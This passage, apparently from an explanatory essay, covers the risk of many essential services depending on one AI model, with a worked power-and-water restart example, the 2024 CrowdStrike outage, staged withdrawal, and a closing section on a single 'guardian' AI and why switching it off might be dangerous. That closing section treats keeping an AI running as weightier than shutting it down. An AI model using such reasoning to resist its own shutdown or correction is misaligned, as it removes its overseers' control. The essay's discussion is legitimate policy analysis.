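The Fable 5 order removed a model from every customer on the same evening. If a grid, a waterworks and a hospital all rely on one model, each may have a good fallback that still fails, because each plan assumes everyone else is working normally. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models and suppliers can spread failures along routes that don't appear on maps of the physical connections between services. Buying from different suppliers helps against a withdrawal, though their models may still make similar errors.

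Suppose one town's power station and waterworks use the same AI. A single crew of specialists can restart either one in 6 hours. The reservoir holds a day's water, but during a power cut the pumps that supply customers run on diesel, and there is enough for 8 hours. The power station can't start without mains water for cooling.

Separately, both plans pass. If only the power station stops, it is back before the diesel runs out. If only the waterworks stops treating water, the reservoir covers the gap. If both stop, the order decides the outcome:

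| The crew starts with | Hour 6 | Hour 8 | Hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power station | Power returns, with 2 hours of diesel left | The pumps run on mains power | Water treatment returns |
| The waterworks | Water treatment returns | The diesel runs out and the mains lose pressure | The power station has no water and can't start |

In the second case, the town is stuck until more diesel arrives, and every hospital and telephone exchange in the area will want the same tanker. The crew might well make this mistake, since water seems more urgent. The two operators can avoid it by agreeing beforehand which service comes first, but only if they know that they share an AI.

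One example of simultaneous loss occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Within hours, airlines, banks, hospitals and some American emergency call centres were having problems. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could check, although CrowdStrike disputed their study.

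CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Somebody had to go to each one, start it in a special mode and delete a file, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure. Most of the delay came from the amount of manual work, and the same would be true if every plant in a region needed an operator on the same night.

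The CrowdStrike outage is an imperfect comparison because the update disabled the computers themselves, while withdrawing an AI leaves screens, databases and local controllers working. The outage caused no widespread cuts to power or water, perhaps because much of the equipment that supplies them does not run on office computers. But CrowdStrike's customers got their software back, and a withdrawn AI may not return.

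After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates to customers in stages. A supplier or a government could withdraw an AI in stages too, starting with users who can easily do without it and giving essential services enough time to complete their handovers. A staged withdrawal would be a mistake if the AI were actively causing harm. But the Fable 5 dispute concerned what some users might do with the model, and nobody claimed that it was misusing anyone's equipment. A short exemption for registered essential services would have added little risk in a case like that. The government would need a register of those services and the AI models they use, which would also show which services share a model.

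### A civilisation with one guardian

Some writers have imagined an extreme case of dependence, in which a whole civilisation relies on one AI for protection. Their arguments are conjecture, because no such system exists and no experiment can test one.

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people and equipped with worldwide surveillance, to hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a possible reason to want something like it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that civilisation could survive only with far stronger policing and global governance. He also recognised that such powers could lead to tyranny.

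If Bostrom's premise were true, switching off the guardian could be the most dangerous thing anyone ever did. Removing it would do about as much harm as a wrong action, so by the break-even rule people should leave it running unless they were almost certain that it had gone wrong, and by then it would probably be too late to act.

Goertzel tried to deal with this by requiring his Nanny to hand over control of the world within 200 years, though to a more intelligent AI and not to people. By then, nobody alive would remember managing without a guardian. Nor could people practise by turning the Nanny off for an afternoon. They could practise on a small scale if they could remove a guardian from one region or one task at a time, but in the world Bostrom describes, one unguarded region might be enough to cause the disaster.
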